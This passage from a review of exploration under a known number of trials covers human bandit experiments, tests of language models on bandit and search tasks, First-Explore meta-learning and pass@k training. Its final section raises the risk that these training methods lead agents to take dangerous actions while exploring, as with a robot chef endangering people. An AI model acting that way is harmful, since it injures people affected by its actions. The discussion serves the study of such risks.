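A known end should have halved experimentation in these rounds, but Hudja and Woods found no significant difference between the known and random endings once they controlled for the round. This is fairly weak evidence that people ignore a known end, because the optimal rates differ by only two to four percentage points and the students' choices were much noisier than that.

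Overall, the students experimented far too often, yet they found the best arm less often than an optimal player would. With two arms and a known number of rounds, they chose it on 70% of rounds, compared with 80% for an optimal player. An otherwise optimal player would have to choose at random on at least a third of rounds to experiment as much as the students did.

Much of the experimentation was also poorly directed. Suppose one arm has one success and one failure, the other has three of each, and two rounds remain. Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5. Playing the less familiar arm first gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.028 for playing the other first, because its result changes the estimate more. The advantage is larger with more rounds left. But in the two-arm problems, when the arms had equal expected rewards and students had not just played the less familiar one,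 they chose it less than 20% of the time.

Hudja and Woods fitted 14 strategies from earlier research and three of their own to each student's choices. The strategy that best fit most students scores each arm by its past rewards and adds a bias towards the arm just played. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds left, but people following it would still experiment less over time because the differences between the arms' scores grow. People may therefore respond to a large difference in the number of choices left, such as one versus six in the Horizon Task, without calculating how much each remaining trial is worth.

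### Language models that settle too soon

Early tests of language models used the same kinds of problem. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the Horizon Task. GPT-3 earned more than human participants but showed no sign of directed exploration, so a good score isn't evidence that a model adjusts to the horizon. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and included a summary of past results.

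*Failing to Explore* (2026) varied the number of interactions that newer models could have with a task. Simple rules that explored and then exploited clearly beat the models on every task, at every number of interactions tested. In the HillSearch task, a model queries points to find the highest value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled early on a local peak and used most of its remaining queries on nearby points, so extra queries would be of little use to it. It is a small model from 2024, and this example may not apply to the far larger systems of late 2026.

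A model can score low because it never collects the information it needs, or because it has the information and still chooses badly. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately, partly on problems where the best arm depends on the features of the situation. For exploitation, reasoning models were the most promising, though too slow or expensive for many uses. Tools and summaries of the data helped other models on problems of medium difficulty, but every model did worse than a simple linear regression, even when the true relationship was not linear.

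The models were more useful for exploration when there were very many possible actions, each with a meaning in words. A model can then suggest a few sensible candidates, which is a different task from deciding how often to try each arm. UCB has to play every arm once before it can compare them, which is impractical if the arms are all the possible answers to an open question.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that language models tend to choose greedily and show a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right action but takes a different one. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning in bandit problems made them explore more and narrowed the gap. However, a model can explore more without adjusting to the number of trials left. A model trained only on runs of 50 trials isn't rewarded for learning what to do differently in a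 run of five.

A simpler approach is to tell the model how many trials are left, as a method called VEX² does in *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks with a limited number of attempts. After each failed attempt, the model receives the task, the rules, a history of its failures and the number of attempts remaining. It then lists possible plans and divides the remaining attempts among them. In a simulated shopping task with five attempts left, the model assigned three to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the options for the current product, and none to repeating earlier attempts. The model doesn't have to follow this division, and it makes a new one after every further failure.

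VEX² gives the model both the number of attempts left and a new way to organise its plans, so any improvement over plain retrying may not come from the number. The Horizon Task's method would isolate the number's effect by giving a model the same history several times, changing only the number of attempts left, and checking whether its next choice changes.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the Horizon Task to evaluate Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices, as a stand-in for human participants. One measure was how well Centaur predicted each free choice a person had made. The input for each prediction included what the person did on earlier trials, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model would explore like a person if it played the whole game itself.

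### Learning when to stop exploring

Training can also build the number of attempts into the agent's behaviour. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related problems so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes. The usual method trains a single policy to maximise total reward across those episodes. Norman and Clune (2024) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that this can teach the agent never to explore.

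One of their test problems is a bandit in which the first arm always gives 0.5 points. The other arms give 0 on average, but some give much more. Suppose the best of them gives 1.5, and a half-trained agent that has found it returns to it on only a quarter of its later pulls. If its other pulls average 0, the agent earns 0.375 per pull, less than the first arm gives. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the first arm. Once it plays only that arm, it no longer finds better ones, so it can't learn to return to them. Four of five training runs with RL², a standard method, ended this way, earning exactly 50 points from 100 pulls.

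First-Explore, Norman and Clune's alternative, trains two policies. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible in one episode, using everything the explore policy has found. The explore policy gets credit when its latest episode helps the exploit policy do better, regardless of the reward earned in that episode. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploring episodes $k$ in a run of fixed length $n$ and keep the $k$ with the highest total reward. Choosing $k$ requires no retraining, so in principle the same policies could be used for shorter runs with a different $k$.

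On the bandit, First-Explore averaged 127.7 points over 100 pulls, against 123.3 for Thompson sampling, 116.8 for UCB and 56.1 for RL². It explored for about ten pulls and then switched sharply to exploitation. Garivier and his co-authors showed that a separate testing phase of fixed length is inefficient in long runs, but this run was short, and First-Explore had trained on many bandits of the same kind.

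In another problem, the best amount of exploration depends on the number of episodes left. The agent moves through a grid with hidden rewards, each drawn uniformly from the range −4 to 2, so visiting a new reward location lowers its total by 1 on average. One location in three has a positive reward, which is worth 1 on average each time the agent returns. Visiting a new location therefore adds an expected 1/3 per later episode, and it raises the expected total only if the agent can return in more than three later episodes. In a run of ten episodes, First-Explore explored in the first two and exploited in the other eight, for an average total of 2.0. The three standard methods earned 0.2 or less.

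First-Explore is short-sighted in its own way, because its explore policy learns to help only the next exploiting episode. It may miss an experiment that would help only after a second experiment. Because $k$ is fixed, the agent also can't stop exploring early after a lucky find or explore for longer after an unlucky start. Norman and Clune suggest training the agent to decide for itself when it has learnt enough.

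### Rewarding the best of several answers

Developers often let a language model answer a problem several times and count the problem as solved if any answer is right. Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, while pass@$k$ training rewards a group of $k$ answers according to the best answer in it.

Suppose exactly one of two candidate answers is right, with a 60% chance that it is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second. An agent with one attempt should give the first answer. An agent with two attempts should try both answers, which guarantees success, because repeating the first would leave the agent's chance of success at 60%.

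In practice, a language model usually generates its $k$ answers independently, so it can't arrange to give one of each. If it gives the first candidate with probability $q$ each time, the chance that at least one of two answers is right is

$$0.6\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]+0.4\left(1-q^2\right)=0.4+1.2q-q^2.$$

This is highest at $q=0.6$. A model that has learnt to answer this way solves more problems when it gets two attempts and fewer when it gets one:

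| Agent | Success with one attempt | Success with two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one attempt, always gives the first answer | 60% | 60% |
| Trained for two independent attempts, gives the first answer 60% of the time | 52% | 76% |
| Knows the number of attempts and remembers what it has tried | 60% | 100% |

Pass@$k$ training thus fits a model to a particular number of attempts, but doesn't teach it to change its behaviour when that number changes. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, showed how to train for any chosen $k$, and found that lowering $k$ during training can improve multi-attempt results while keeping single-attempt results strong.

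The variety that pass@$k$ rewards differs from exploration in a bandit, where an agent tries an uncertain arm because the result will improve later choices. When answers are independent, the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, so variety helps only because a single success is enough. If every right answer earned a point and the agent got no feedback, it should give the first answer twice, which earns an expected 1.2 points, rather than give each answer once, which earns exactly 1. With feedback after the first attempt, it should repeat the first answer if it was right and switch if it was wrong, which earns an expected 1.6 points.

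### Longer runs and permanent losses

Most of the games people played in these experiments lasted no more than a few dozen choices, and First-Explore's bandit ran for 100 pulls. A rule that does little harm in games this short could lose a lot of reward in longer ones. In Song's task with rewards between 0 and 1, the right starting threshold is 0.75 for a nine-trial sequence and 0.99 for a 10,000-trial sequence. Someone who looked only at the share of trials remaining would start both with the same threshold. If it was 0.75, they would settle after about four tries on a reward averaging 0.875, and lose roughly 12% of what the best policy would earn over 10,000 trials. It is not known whether people would use this rule in sequences that long.

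Players in these bandit games can't lose the chance to continue, so the games can't show whether people or language models become more willing to risk a permanent loss near the end of a run, as an agent that only maximises reward does. An experiment to test this would have to include an action that might end the run, and offer it with different numbers of trials remaining.

Both training methods could make such risks worse. First-Explore's explore policy isn't trained to maximize its own rewards, so a penalty for a dangerous action has very little effect on it. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people or damages the kitchen while trying a new recipe, and suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy's training. Pass@$k$ training gives full credit if one attempt in ten succeeds, however bad the other nine are. This is harmless when the attempts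 are answers to a mathematics problem that nobody acts on, but it can be harmful when each attempt changes something outside the test.
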